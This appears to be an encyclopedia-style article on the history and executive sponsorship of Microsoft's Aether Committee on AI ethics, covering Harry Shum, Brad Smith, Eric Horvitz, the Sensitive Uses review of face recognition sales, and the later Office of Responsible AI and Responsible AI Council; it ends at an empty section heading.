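# Harry Shum, Brad Smith and the executive sponsorship of Microsoft's Aether Committee

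## What the Aether Committee does and why it needs executive backing

The Aether Committee is an internal advisory body at Microsoft. It studies the ethics and effects of artificial intelligence and recommends which uses of the technology the company should support, limit or refuse. Microsoft dates the committee to 2016. The name is an acronym, which Microsoft first wrote as AETHER, for "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research". The company had added the word "Effects" by 2020, when it published *Our approach to responsible AI*.

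In a March 2018 email to all staff, *Satya Nadella email to employees*, Microsoft's chief executive credited two senior colleagues, Harry Shum and Brad Smith, with establishing Aether, though neither chaired it. The committee gives advice, but others decide whether Microsoft takes it, so Aether has always needed backing from someone with more authority.

Five people matter to that story. Harry Shum led AI and Research, the engineering and research division Microsoft formed in 2016. Brad Smith is Microsoft's vice chair and president. Eric Horvitz, a long-serving Microsoft researcher, has chaired Aether and became the company's first Chief Scientific Officer in March 2020, as Bekker reported in *Horvitz Assumes New Role as Chief Scientific Officer at Microsoft* (2020). Kevin Scott is chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. He and Smith lead the company's Responsible AI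 Council, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Natasha Crampton, once Aether's chief counsel, is Chief Responsible AI Officer and heads the Office of Responsible AI, which now writes and administers Microsoft's internal AI rules.

### Members and working groups

Aether draws its members from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy. In 2020 it also included people from sales and a representative of Microsoft's Office of the Chief Economist, according to IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* (Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after users got it to repeat abuse.) The mix is useful because engineers can judge whether a face recognition system is accurate enough for a given job, lawyers can judge whether a police force may lawfully use it, and salespeople will know what the customer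 wants to do with it.

Much of Aether's detailed work happens in working groups co-chaired by experts in each subject, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website. By 2020 there were six, covering sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, the intelligibility of AI reasoning and recommendations, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. Microsoft's research arm calls Aether a "cross-company board" and says its own researchers lead some of this work.

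Several of the groups produced software as well as advice. Fairlearn helps developers measure and reduce bias in a model, and InterpretML helps them see why a model gives the answers it does. An engineer can use these tools without asking anyone's permission, but the sensitive uses group dealt with turning away paying customers, which does require permission.

### How a case moved through the early process

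In 2017 this group proposed a test for deciding which projects needed special scrutiny before release. A proposed product or service counts as a sensitive use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any one of the following:

1. causing a person significant physical or psychological injury;
2. seriously harming a person's legal position or life opportunities, which includes legal status (whether the law treats someone as an adult, a guardian or a citizen, say), rights in the criminal justice system, and access to things like credit, housing, healthcare or a job;
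3. restricting or undermining a person's human rights, among them privacy, free expression, freedom of movement and peaceful assembly.

The words "or misuse" widen the test considerably, because a product with a harmless purpose still qualifies if someone could readily use it to cause harm. Crampton gave examples at a forum in Brussels, which Information Age reported in *How does the Microsoft Office of Responsible AI ensure compliance?* A system that misidentifies a loan applicant could lead a lender to refuse the loan. Safety-critical uses raise the risk of injury. City-wide surveillance in a country with a poor human rights record threatens freedom of assembly and speech.

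Horvitz's page calls the definition "remarkably stable", which is broadly fair, though the wording has changed. Crampton described the second criterion in Brussels as the denial of consequential services, but the fuller version also covers a system that wrongly classifies a migrant's status, even if no one then refuses that person a service. IT Pro's 2020 list included anything involving the public sector, which is not one of the three criteria.

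Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a unit in its online training material, follows a real case through the review. A law enforcement agency asked for a face recognition system with three uses: checking drivers' identities during traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and confirming who prisoners were as they moved around inside. The human rights criterion plainly applied. A false match at the roadside can end in a wrongful arrest, and Microsoft noted research showing that such systems more often mistake the identities of women and minorities. An employee reported all three uses for review, and they went to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. (In Microsoft's telling the Office of Responsible AI already exists and helps to gather the facts. Before 2019 Aether operated the review program itself.)

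The group examined each case in detail, compared it with decisions on earlier ones, and wrote guidance for the product team. Here it considered the three uses separately. It judged the traffic stops premature because neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the damage when a match was wrong. It supported a proof of concept for the two uses inside the prison, on condition that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff, and the customer came back to Microsoft before going further. Microsoft explained its concerns, and the customer dropped the roadside plan.

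This may well be the case described in Microsoft (2021), which recounts how the company turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. It dates that red line to "as early as 2018". If so, Microsoft made the decision during the years when Aether handled such reviews alone.

The working group took novel or difficult cases to the main Aether Committee, which discussed them and refined the recommendation. If questions remained, Aether went to the Senior Leadership Team, the executives around the chief executive, with a summary of the case, the results of both earlier discussions, and often several options with an assessment of each one's benefits and drawbacks. If the police request had gone that far, the options might have ranged from refusing the customer altogether to supplying only the prison system or accepting all three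 uses under conditions. Aether could explain the risks of each option, but the executives had to choose among them and accept the loss of revenue or the risk to the public.

### Advice, authority and the role of a sponsor

According to Microsoft's training material on governance, the Senior Leadership Team is the "final decision-maker" on the most sensitive, novel and significant cases, and Aether has an advisory role. IT Pro was more critical in 2020, describing Aether as a non-binding body that promoted "fairly vague principles" and could neither create policy nor enforce it.

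Two years earlier, Horvitz had given a rather different impression, telling an AI ethics conference in Pittsburgh that "this committee has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", according to GeekWire. As chair, Horvitz had reason to speak well of the committee, but the California refusal is a concrete example of what Horvitz described, and IT Pro's description is compatible with it. Aether's recommendations could go up to senior leadership, but its power to stop a sale depended on executives being willing to lose the money.

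The police case complicates this a little, because the working group itself settled what Microsoft would support, and Microsoft does not describe a senior executive stepping in. An advisory body could therefore decide many cases in practice. But a sales team is more likely to accept a refusal from a panel of experts if it expects an appeal to senior executives to fail. Executive backing would then matter even in cases that never reach an executive, and if a committee lost that backing, other teams might ignore its advice long before anyone changed its formal role. This is an inference from how the process worked, though it seems a safe one for any adviser whose advice can cost another department revenue.

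An *executive sponsor* is the senior executive who provides this backing by giving an internal body its mandate and taking its advice to the top of the company. The sponsor may not be involved in its daily work. The *chair*, who at Aether has been Horvitz, runs the committee's work. A *member* contributes expertise or the view of a department. Members can be senior without being sponsors. Nadella wrote that Aether brought together "senior leaders from across the company", so many influential people belonged to it without being responsible for its standing.

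Nadella's email credits Shum and Smith with establishing the committee. It does not call them sponsors, but the term fits what two executives of their rank could do for such a committee. Redmond Channel Partner (2018) reported the same day that they would lead it, which makes them sound like its chairs. The distinction matters when someone leaves, because a committee can lose a sponsor but keep its chair, members and meetings, and outsiders may not notice the change.

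### The Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, with help from Aether. IT Pro dates it to 2018, but the same article reports that Crampton was in charge from July 2019, and Microsoft counts the Office's case reviews from that month, so 2019 is better supported. The industry analyst McQuire writes in *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum* that the public heard of the Office in January 2020. McQuire also places it within Corporate, External and Legal Affairs, Microsoft's legal and policy division. This gave the Office a fixed place in the company's hierarchy, whereas Aether was a committee of people from many departments.

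IT Pro wrote that Microsoft created the Office because Aether's limits had become obvious. Crampton described the Office more diplomatically, as "the governance complement to the advisory function" of the committee. The Office took on three pieces of work.

The Sensitive Uses review moved from Aether to the Office, and employees now reported cases there. The Office collected the facts and looked for a precedent with a Responsible AI Champ, an employee whom managers had picked to advise a product or sales team on these questions. Aether's working group saw a case only if no precedent fitted or the case needed more expertise. From there, a case could still go through the main committee to the Senior Leadership Team. The volume alone would have strained a committee. Microsoft had processed more than 200 reviews by January 2021, and by June 2026 the total since 2019 had passed 1,900, including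 over 450 in the previous twelve months.

The Office also took charge of the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns Microsoft's broad AI principles into requirements for product teams. Its staff wrote the Standard with Aether's experts. Microsoft issued a first version internally in the fall of 2019 and tested it in ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Some teams struggled with how open-ended it was and asked for more concrete criteria, and the second version set firmer requirements. The Office also became responsible for Microsoft's efforts to influence laws and standards on AI.

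Once the Standard required a Sensitive Uses review, product teams could not treat it as optional advice from a committee, so ordinary cases depended less on a sponsor's personal authority. The requirement was in place by the time Microsoft (2022) described how it had handled Custom Neural Voice, a product that can imitate a particular person's speech. After the review, Microsoft restricted which customers could have the product, defined acceptable uses in advance, and added technical checks to make sure that the speaker was taking part. Unprecedented cases still relied more on a sponsor's authority, because someone at the top of the company had to decide them.

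### What Aether kept

After 2019 Aether concentrated on new questions that no rule covered yet. It advised senior leadership, the Office and the engineering teams, and it ran special studies. In some of these, which Microsoft calls Laser studies, experts from several teams spend weeks or months on a single emerging technology. They look for dangerous capabilities and likely failures, propose immediate fixes and longer research, and share the results with senior leadership.

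Two of the studies examined GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4, both before release. The product teams had the guidance months before either became generally available. Horvitz (2022), in *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, listed what the Copilot study found. The tool could produce code with security holes, leak information or generate offensive content, and it might help people make malicious software at scale. Programmers could also come to trust it too much. The study led to more than thirty requests, and Horvitz recorded new safety features and intensive monitoring as results. As an advisory body, Aether could request changes but not order them. Meeting the requests took what Horvitz called "cross-org mobilization", which meant work by parts of the company that Aether did not manage.

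In 2019 an Aether team studied fabricated images, audio and video, and concluded that detection software would eventually fail. The team instead worked on ways to certify where a piece of media came from and what had happened to it since. This work led to Project Origin, with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The New York Times, and later to an industry coalition and the technical standard called Content Credentials.

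The boundary between Aether and the Office of Responsible AI has shifted somewhat since Microsoft drew it in 2019. In 2025 the Office started its own Emerging Technologies program to examine capabilities such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer, and to give product teams early guidance on risks that formal policy does not yet cover. This is very close to the work Aether had kept for itself.

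## Founding statements: Harry Shum and Brad Smith behind the committee

Satya Nadella's email of March 29, 2018 was mostly about a reorganization. Terry Myerson, who had run Windows, was leaving, and Microsoft was regrouping its engineers into three groups. Rajesh Jha would lead Windows, Office and devices, Scott Guthrie would lead the cloud business and the AI platform, and Harry Shum would continue to lead AI and Research.

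Nadella mentions Aether near the end. He wrote that Shum and Smith had established the committee to work on "proactive formulation of internal policies" and on how Microsoft should respond to particular issues. It was meant to keep Microsoft's AI work true to the company's values and beneficial to society. As examples of the wider effort, Nadella cited tools for detecting bias in AI systems and new requirements under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Between them, Shum and Smith had the engineers to build the tools and the lawyers to handle the GDPR work, which was mostly legal.

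Nadella's description of Aether as formulating policy seems to give the committee more power than IT Pro did two years later, when it reported that Aether could not create policy. Nadella may have meant that Aether would draft policies for others to adopt, which would be roughly consistent with IT Pro's account.

The reorganization also gave Shum some influence outside AI and Research. Guthrie received two new AI teams, one working on speech, vision and mixed reality and the other on machine learning services and tools. Nadella told both to take guidance from Shum "on all AI-related areas". This was useful to Aether, at least in principle, because an ethics committee whose backer ran only research labs would have had little influence over what Guthrie's engineers released.

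Nadella did not say in the email when Shum and Smith had established the committee, who chaired it, or what either of them would do for it afterward. He also did not mention Eric Horvitz.

### Two pairs of founders

Aether was at least eight months old by then. In July 2017, Horvitz wrote in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* that Microsoft had "recently announced" an Aether advisory panel, which had representatives from every division and advised Nadella and the senior leadership team. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Takes Spotlight Off Windows in AI-Focused Reorg* was therefore wrong to treat the committee as created by the 2018 email. eWEEK stayed closer to Nadella's wording, describing an internal committee "established by" the two executives.

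Press reports from 2017 link the panel to Horvitz. Citing Bloomberg, Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* said that Horvitz would lead it, "reporting directly to Nadella", and that Microsoft intended it as a check on its own AI development. The Irish Times' *Putting humans centre stage in the AI race* credited the panel to Microsoft Research AI, a new lab of about a hundred people under Horvitz. This is probably a mix-up, since Microsoft announced the lab and the panel at about the same time and Horvitz described them separately.

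In a post that Microsoft (2017) published on July 12, Shum wrote that AI should reflect "our shared societal values" and that people should be able to understand how AI tools work and what data they use. The post covers the new lab, the company's research plans and its membership of the Partnership on AI, an industry body, but does not mention Aether. Nadella's email, eight months later, seems to be the earliest public document that connects Shum with the committee.

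Later accounts again omit Shum. According to Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz and Smith co-founded Aether in 2016. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* named the same pair in 2019 but dated the founding to 2017. Smith's role is secure because both versions name him as a founder, but they disagree on whether the other founder was Shum or Horvitz.

Nadella's account is the best single piece of evidence because it comes from the chief executive and dates from within two years of the events. Horvitz was there too, but his web page covers work on GPT-4, so its present text is much later, and he is one of the two candidates for the credit. The *Sloan* article is a profile of Tim O'Brien, who took up a full-time post in AI policy and ethics at Microsoft in May 2018, worked closely with Smith's legal team and reported in part to Horvitz. The article's history of Aether probably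 came from O'Brien, though it doesn't say so. If it did, the article may not be independent support for Horvitz, because O'Brien was close to both of the people it credits.

In a 2022 lecture, Horvitz showed Nadella's sentence on a slide with "[we]" in place of Shum's and Smith's names. The brackets mark the change, and the audience may not have needed the names, but anyone who knows the email only from that slide will not learn that Nadella credited Shum and Smith.

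Sources differ on when the committee was founded. Microsoft gave 2016 in its 2020 fact sheet, and IT Pro gave 2017. Horvitz's page gives 2016 as the founding date and 2017 as the committee's "first year". Most likely, executives agreed on the committee late in 2016, it started work in 2017, and outsiders counted from the announcement that summer. Microsoft does not appear to have published a charter or minutes that would confirm this.

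### What the difference between sponsor and chair explains

Redmond Channel Partner reported that Shum and Smith would lead Aether, while Xconomy reported that Horvitz would. Both can be right if the two executives sponsored the committee and Horvitz chaired it. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019) words this most carefully, describing a committee of more than 100 Microsoft employees "led at the executive level" by Smith and Shum, which allows for someone else to have run the meetings.

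The distinction may also help with the founders. *Microsoft Forms Massive AI Research Group* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2016) reported that Microsoft put all of Microsoft Research inside AI and Research when it created the group in September 2016. Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research, therefore worked in Shum's organization. Chief executives often thank the head of a division for something that a more junior person organized. Horvitz and Smith could have set up the committee while Shum gave it his division's authority, and Nadella could then have named the two most senior people involved. However, none of the accounts describes it this way, and it does not explain why Horvitz's page omits Shum.

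If the panel reported directly to Nadella, as Xconomy wrote, it didn't need Shum to pass on its advice. Shum could still have helped by getting engineers to give Aether their time and take its recommendations seriously. He may have become involved only after the 2017 announcement, which would be consistent with his own post not mentioning a role, but is harder to reconcile with Nadella's "have established".

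None of these accounts calls Shum or Smith a "sponsor"; the phrase in Axios is the nearest equivalent. The word describes their role, and there is no sign that Microsoft used it as a title. Without a title to fill, Microsoft would have had no particular reason to announce a successor when a sponsor left.

### What each executive could offer

Shum led AI and Research, which built AI systems. The group began with more than 5,000 engineers and computer scientists from Microsoft Research and the teams behind the Bing search engine, the Cortana assistant and the company's robotics work. By July 2017 it had about 7,500. Aether's working groups needed researchers who could measure bias in a model or explain its answers, and many of Microsoft's best worked for Shum. It is not known how much of their time Shum gave to Aether.

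Smith was president and chief legal officer. According to *Commissioner — Brad Smith*, a profile from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, he now leads about 2,000 business, legal and corporate affairs staff in 54 countries, though the number may have been different in 2018. The department was useful to Aether because its lawyers could work out what a contract allowed a customer to do with a product and how human rights law applied to that use. Crampton, Aether's chief counsel, presumably came from Smith's side of the company.

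Smith was also the company's main public advocate on these questions. O'Brien told *Sloan* that part of the new job was to spread Smith's ideas more widely than Smith had time to do in person.

### Shum on building responsibility into products

In January 2018, Microsoft published a book about AI and society. In *The Future Computed*, the blog post announcing the book, Smith and Shum (2018) said that they had written the foreword and their teams the contents, though people sometimes treat the book as the two executives' work. In the post, they list six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. They also ask how society should govern the technology. The post does not mention Aether, although Horvitz's page lists developing and refining Microsoft's AI principles among the committee's efforts.

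Smith and Shum raised different concerns in a joint interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018). Smith wanted to include other people in a discussion that the technology industry was having with itself. AI systems already helped to decide who got loans, jobs and parole, and Shum said that bias could enter through the data, the model or the training without anyone intending it. He wanted "shipping criteria", tests that an AI system would have to pass before release, as Microsoft products already did for accessibility. "But we're not there yet," he added.

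Fourteen months later, Microsoft still had no such step. Shum spoke at the EmTech Digital conference in San Francisco on March 25, 2019, according to Cosmic Log's *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist* (2019). MIT Technology Review, which ran the event, reported Shum as saying that the industry needed to "engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology". He said Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility checks its products went through before release.

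Shum cited face recognition as an example of what engineers could do. Face recognition systems were bad at identifying people with dark skin, and Microsoft had improved its own by expanding its databases with photographs altered to show a wider range of skin colors, eyebrows and lighting. Shum also said that technology alone could not solve such problems and that companies needed help from universities and the rest of the industry.

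These remarks show that Shum wanted ethics checks to become a routine part of engineering, as a sponsor in his position might be expected to. They are weaker evidence about Aether, because MIT Technology Review mentioned Microsoft's AI ethics committee but did not connect it with the planned review or describe Shum's part in either. The Responsible AI Standard followed that fall, so the promise made in March had some substance.

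### Smith on the sales Microsoft refused

Smith's statements were about customers. At a Stanford University conference in April 2019, he explained why Microsoft had turned down the California police (Claims Journal, 2019). Officers would have scanned the face of everyone they pulled over and compared it with a database of suspects. Because developers had trained the technology mostly on pictures of white people and men, Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than others. "We said this technology is not your answer," Smith recalled. A month later, he told NPR (2019) that a driver whose face matched would have been "taken downtown for further questioning".

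At Stanford, Smith described two other decisions. Microsoft had declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free, because the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. But it had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison, because it judged that the setting was limited and the system would make the prison safer.

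The Claims Journal report does not mention Aether, but there is good evidence elsewhere linking the committee to the California case. Microsoft said its sensitive uses review helped it decide to refuse. Smith was already describing the refusal three months before Crampton took charge of the Office of Responsible AI, so Aether's working group almost certainly handled the case.

Microsoft added that the same review had helped it conclude that face recognition needed new laws, which the company called for in 2018. Smith, one of Aether's two sponsors, became the public voice of that campaign. The campaign is the clearest example of how his backing could help turn a review's conclusion into a public position of the company.

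The prison is harder to identify. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that Aether helped determine policy on face recognition in a federal prison in the United States, which may be the prison Smith meant. In Microsoft's training material, however, a single law enforcement agency asks for face recognition both at the roadside and in prison. A local police department in California would not run a federal prison, so Microsoft may have combined two customers into one teaching example, or the example may describe another customer altogether. Nothing on record connects the foreign capital with Aether.

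CIO Dive gave an even stronger version of the claim about lost sales that Horvitz made in Pittsburgh a year before Smith's speech. It reported that Microsoft had "systematically terminated" sales of AI to potential customers who would violate its human rights commitments. The outlet later updated the article to reflect Horvitz's comments on the company's position and added a statement from Microsoft, so "systematically" may be too strong.

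Shum did not mention a refused sale in his remarks to Axios or at EmTech, so there is better public evidence of Smith's support for the kind of decision Aether recommended than of Shum's. This may only reflect their jobs, since a company's president usually explains why it turned down a government customer.

### The Berkeley case study

In May 2020, Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, compared three attempts to put AI principles into practice: Aether, OpenAI's gradual release of its language model GPT-2, and the adoption of AI principles by the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. According to VentureBeat, Newman concluded that Aether illustrates the need for ethical leadership from the top but may not be an ideal model for other organizations.

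Newman also found that Aether had helped write Microsoft's internal policy on contracts with the Department of Defense. This supports Nadella's description of a committee that would formulate policy, and makes IT Pro's version look a little too dismissive.

The study's design could not test its conclusion about leadership, plausible as that conclusion is. Neither OpenAI nor the OECD offers an example of a company ethics committee without senior backing, so the study could not show how Aether would have done without it. Newman drew partly on interviews with leaders at the three organizations, including Horvitz, and the chair of an advisory committee has good reason to value support from senior leaders. VentureBeat does not report which of Microsoft's leaders Newman meant, and Shum had left the company three months earlier.

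Google is a closer comparison, which Axios made in April 2019. Google had just disbanded an outside AI ethics board amid protests, a week after appointing it, and some insiders complained that Google had not consulted many of its own experts. But Google also had an internal committee, with a much lower profile than Aether, and Axios said Microsoft had an easier time because it stated its principles early and stuck to them.

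## Personnel announcements of 2019 and 2020: Shum leaves and Horvitz is promoted

On November 13, 2019, Microsoft confirmed that Harry Shum was leaving after 23 years. Kevin Scott took over Shum's duties immediately while remaining chief technology officer, and Shum was to leave on February 1, 2020, according to GeekWire. Shum therefore had no division to run during his last eleven weeks at Microsoft. If sponsoring Aether was part of running AI and Research, his sponsorship ended in November rather than when he left the company.

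The date of Shum's departure is slightly uncertain. Microsoft's *Harry Shum*, a profile on the company's research site, gives March 1 as the end of his time as executive vice president. But reporters writing in March said that he had left in February, as planned, so the later date may be a formality or a mistake. Accounts also differ on what he would do next. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s head of AI and research to leave the company* reported that he would advise Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, after leaving, while Northwest Asian Weekly (2019) reported that he would advise them until he left. In either case, Shum could still have recommended Aether to Nadella, but he no longer had engineers to offer it.

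### What Scott took over

Shum had been responsible for Microsoft's overall AI strategy, its long-range research and development, and AI product groups that included the Bing search engine. He had also led Microsoft Research and worked to connect it with engineering teams elsewhere in the company. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft AI and Research Group EVP Harry Shum is leaving the company* reported that Scott took over all of these responsibilities.

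Microsoft had made Scott chief technology officer in January 2017, soon after it bought LinkedIn, where he had run infrastructure. He reported directly to Nadella, whereas several other chief technology officers at Microsoft reported to the heads of their business units (Fortune, 2017). Business Insider's *Microsoft is losing a key AI exec during a crucial moment* (2019) described his work up to then as largely that of a futurist, helping the company follow industry trends and spot opportunities. He had not been responsible for research and development. His part in Microsoft's AI work had been to recruit engineering leaders and hold events such as AI 365, a discussion forum.

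Scott already had access to Nadella, and in November 2019 he also gained Shum's researchers and engineers. On paper, he then had everything that had made Shum useful to an ethics committee.

GeekWire, Bloomberg and Business Insider did not mention Aether when they reported the handover. Nadella's tribute to Shum, which MSPoweruser quoted from an email to employees, did not mention it either. It praised Shum's contributions to "computer science and AI" and thanked him for his "leadership and partnership". Less than two years earlier, Nadella had told employees that Shum and Smith established the committee. Microsoft does not appear to have named a new sponsor at the time of the handover or when it announced further changes the following March.

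This may not mean much, since there was no formal title to hand over and business reporters were focused on other matters. Business Insider worried that Microsoft had lost someone good at turning research into products it could sell, just as its AI business was taking shape.

The view that Scott inherited Shum's role at Aether is therefore an inference. The main argument for it is that Scott took over all of Shum's responsibilities, including the researchers on whom Aether's working groups relied. He also went on to lead the Responsible AI Council with Smith, but that later role is weak evidence of what he took on in 2019. The argument against is that a successor does not inherit credit for founding a committee. Shum's support may have been personal, in which case Smith could have carried on as the only sponsor for a time. Microsoft had also just set up the Office of Responsible AI, so ordinary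 reviews needed a sponsor less than before. Scott probably now controlled the people and money Shum had been able to lend to Aether, but it is unclear whether he took an interest in the committee in his first months.

### Horvitz moves from the laboratories to an advisory office

As part of Scott's reorganization, Microsoft made Eric Horvitz, Aether's chair, its first Chief Scientific Officer in the week of March 9, 2020, and put Peter Lee in charge of Microsoft Research. The changes came at Scott's behest, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft adds a chief scientific officer to its upper leadership* (2020).

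Until then Horvitz had directed research laboratories in Redmond, New York, Montreal, Bangalore, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Cambridge (England). That job gave him a say in hiring and in which projects got people and money, while the new one was advisory. Microsoft said that Horvitz would provide "cross-company leadership" on scientific matters and on questions "at the intersection of technology, people and society". Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft taps first chief scientist* quoted more of the statement, which said that "he and his org" would also start new initiatives, give guidance on company priorities and assess where Microsoft should invest in science and technology. Horvitz thus kept some staff, though Microsoft did not say how many.

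Horvitz described the job on LinkedIn as a chance to "more deeply shape our company's activities, focus of attention, investments". He wrote that it combined three of his passions. HRM Asia's *Microsoft appoints first ever Chief Scientific Officer* quoted one of them, which was using the best available picture of the future "to help guide our near-term investments". This is quite close to what Aether did when it warned product teams about a technology before release.

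But AI ethics was only one of many subjects in the post, which Microsoft had not designed around Aether. Horvitz's office would cover biology, medical informatics, physics, sustainability, economics and the social and behavioral sciences, along with "AI principles, applications and directions". Bekker (2020), in *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer*, placed the appointment in the context of Microsoft's move into quantum computing and health care and its new plan to become carbon negative.

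Lee, a former Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined Microsoft in 2010, took over the laboratories and kept his job as head of Microsoft Healthcare. He also took charge of the teams that try to turn research into new businesses, which GeekWire listed as Research Canvas, Healthcare NExt and Foundry99. Thurrott's *Microsoft Appoints First Chief Scientific Officer, Unifies Research Groups* reported that Microsoft expected Lee to bring its health projects and its research closer together. Lee therefore had plenty of work for the researchers that was unrelated to Aether.

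(In 2026, GeekWire dated Lee's leadership of Microsoft Research from September 2022. The reports from March 2020 agree with one another and date from the week of the appointment, so the later date may refer to a change of title.)

GeekWire, Business Insider and Engadget all covered Horvitz's promotion without naming his new manager. Scott is the most likely candidate, because Horvitz already worked in the organization that Scott had taken over from Shum, and Scott was behind the change. Scott also seems to have kept research in his portfolio, since MIT Technology Review's *Kevin Scott*, a later conference biography, gives his title as executive vice president of Technology and Research. But a company-wide adviser might well report to the chief executive, as the press said in 2017 that Horvitz would do as head of Aether. If Horvitz did report to Scott in 2020, Aether's chair worked under the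 executive who ran research, much as before.

### Did Horvitz remain chair?

Horvitz continued to lead Aether when he stopped running the laboratories. Engadget's *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer* reported at the time that he "co-chairs" the committee, but did not name the other chair. Later biographies drop the "co-". Microsoft's current one describes Horvitz as the person who "founded and chairs" Aether, and Harvard Medical School uses the same text, so it is not independent support. A second chair may have later stepped down, or Engadget may have confused the main committee with its working groups, which do have co-chairs.

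Horvitz's roles in 2026 are reasonably clear. In June he signed a post about biosecurity on Microsoft's policy blog as Chief Scientific Officer, and in September Microsoft's biography of him still listed him as Aether's chair. His website lists the committee under "Advisory Committees and Service" but gives no role, which is a little odd because the same list calls him "founding chair" of the Partnership on AI. This omission is weaker evidence than Microsoft's biography.

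In November 2020, after his promotion, Horvitz said in *On Responsibilities and Ethics with the Development and Fielding of AI*, a recorded interview for a workshop, that he had "collaborated with Brad Smith and Harry Shum" four years earlier to set up Aether and its working groups. Because he named all three, his statement largely reconciles the accounts that credit two different pairs of founders.

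Horvitz's account calls for some caution because a speaker is likely to be generous to a host. He ended by thanking "Harry" and the organizing committee for putting the workshop together, and the Chinese subtitles make clear that he meant Shum. But Horvitz was sharing credit he could have kept, and all three names fit the rest of the evidence better than either pair does. Microsoft's current biography of Horvitz, by contrast, names neither executive as a founder.

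### What the promotion meant for Aether

On the more favorable of two readings, Horvitz's change of job gave Aether's chair standing of his own. A laboratory director who objected to a product was one research manager among several, whereas a Chief Scientific Officer had a company-wide brief to advise on priorities and investments, explicitly including AI principles. Business Insider had the impression that Horvitz would take on some of the company-wide guidance on AI that Shum would otherwise have given. That would have been a gain for Aether, given Shum's influence over the cloud division's AI teams, but Microsoft did not say that anyone now had to take guidance from Horvitz.

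On a less favorable reading, Horvitz lost control of the researchers who did much of Aether's work. As a director he could have given a scientist six months to build a tool for measuring bias. After March 2020 he had to persuade Lee or find the people in his own office. In March 2026 Lee became president of Microsoft Science, and Igor Tsyganskiy took over Microsoft Research while remaining the company's global chief information security officer. Lee has since announced that he is leaving Microsoft (Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*). If Horvitz had an understanding with Lee about researchers' time, he would have needed a new one with Tsyganskiy.

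The loss was probably smaller than it looks, though. Aether had always depended on lawyers, engineers and salespeople whom Horvitz did not manage. The committee studied GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 after his promotion, so it could evidently still find experts. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reports that Lee himself helped to assess GPT-4 before its release, but does not connect that work with Aether. Leaving the laboratories was not necessarily a demotion, either. When Lee gave up the same responsibility six years later, he said that his new role was "designed to reduce my management responsibilities" and leave more time for technical work. Horvitz may have welcomed the change for similar reasons.

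The first reading therefore seems stronger, up to a point. The promotion made Horvitz a more prominent adviser, but he still needed someone above him to stop a sale or order a change to a product. His remarks in November 2020 suggest that he knew this. Asked what he had learned from leading Aether, he first mentioned the number of teams that had to work together in a company as large as Microsoft. His second lesson was the importance of having top leadership, "right up to the CEO", enthusiastic and supportive enough "to have our backs". Near the end he said that nobody could start such an effort and expect it to spread through a company by itself, and that "leadership involvement must be consistent and continual".

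Horvitz was giving general advice to other organizations and cited Nadella as an example of good support, so he was not complaining about Microsoft. Still, he had been Chief Scientific Officer for eight months by then and did not suggest that the title had made executive backing less necessary.

Another of Horvitz's lessons bears more directly on Shum's departure. He said it was difficult to turn a "flurry of ideas" about ethics into working policies and technologies, and that prototypes needed hardening before a company could use them. Shum's division existed to do this kind of work, and in 2020 most of the engineers who could do it for Aether worked for Scott. Yet Horvitz did not mention Scott. He said Smith and Shum had helped him set up the committee and Nadella had supported it.

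## Governance documents and outside reporting: the council led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott

The Responsible AI Council, which Kevin Scott chairs with Brad Smith, is the best evidence that Scott came to back Microsoft's ethics work. Natasha Crampton described the council on May 1, 2023, in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. Nadella had supported its creation to oversee responsible AI work across the company. The Aether Committee and the Office of Responsible AI took part, as did senior business leaders who were accountable for putting the work into practice.

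Crampton called the meetings "challenging and refreshing", though someone who reported to one of the chairs was unlikely to call them dull in public.

Microsoft does not appear to have published when it formed the council. It existed by the spring of 2023 and had met often enough for Crampton to generalize about its meetings. Smith did not mention it in a long memo he wrote in June 2021 about responsible AI and other legal work, so the council may have come later. But the memo was about his own department, and he had no particular need to mention a company-wide body. The council most likely formed between mid-2021 and early 2023, though an earlier start is possible.

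The missing date matters because Scott took over Harry Shum's group in November 2019, three and a half years before Crampton's post. Scott's leadership of the council shows that he had a formal role in responsible AI by 2023, but not who backed Aether in 2020 or 2021.

### What the council does

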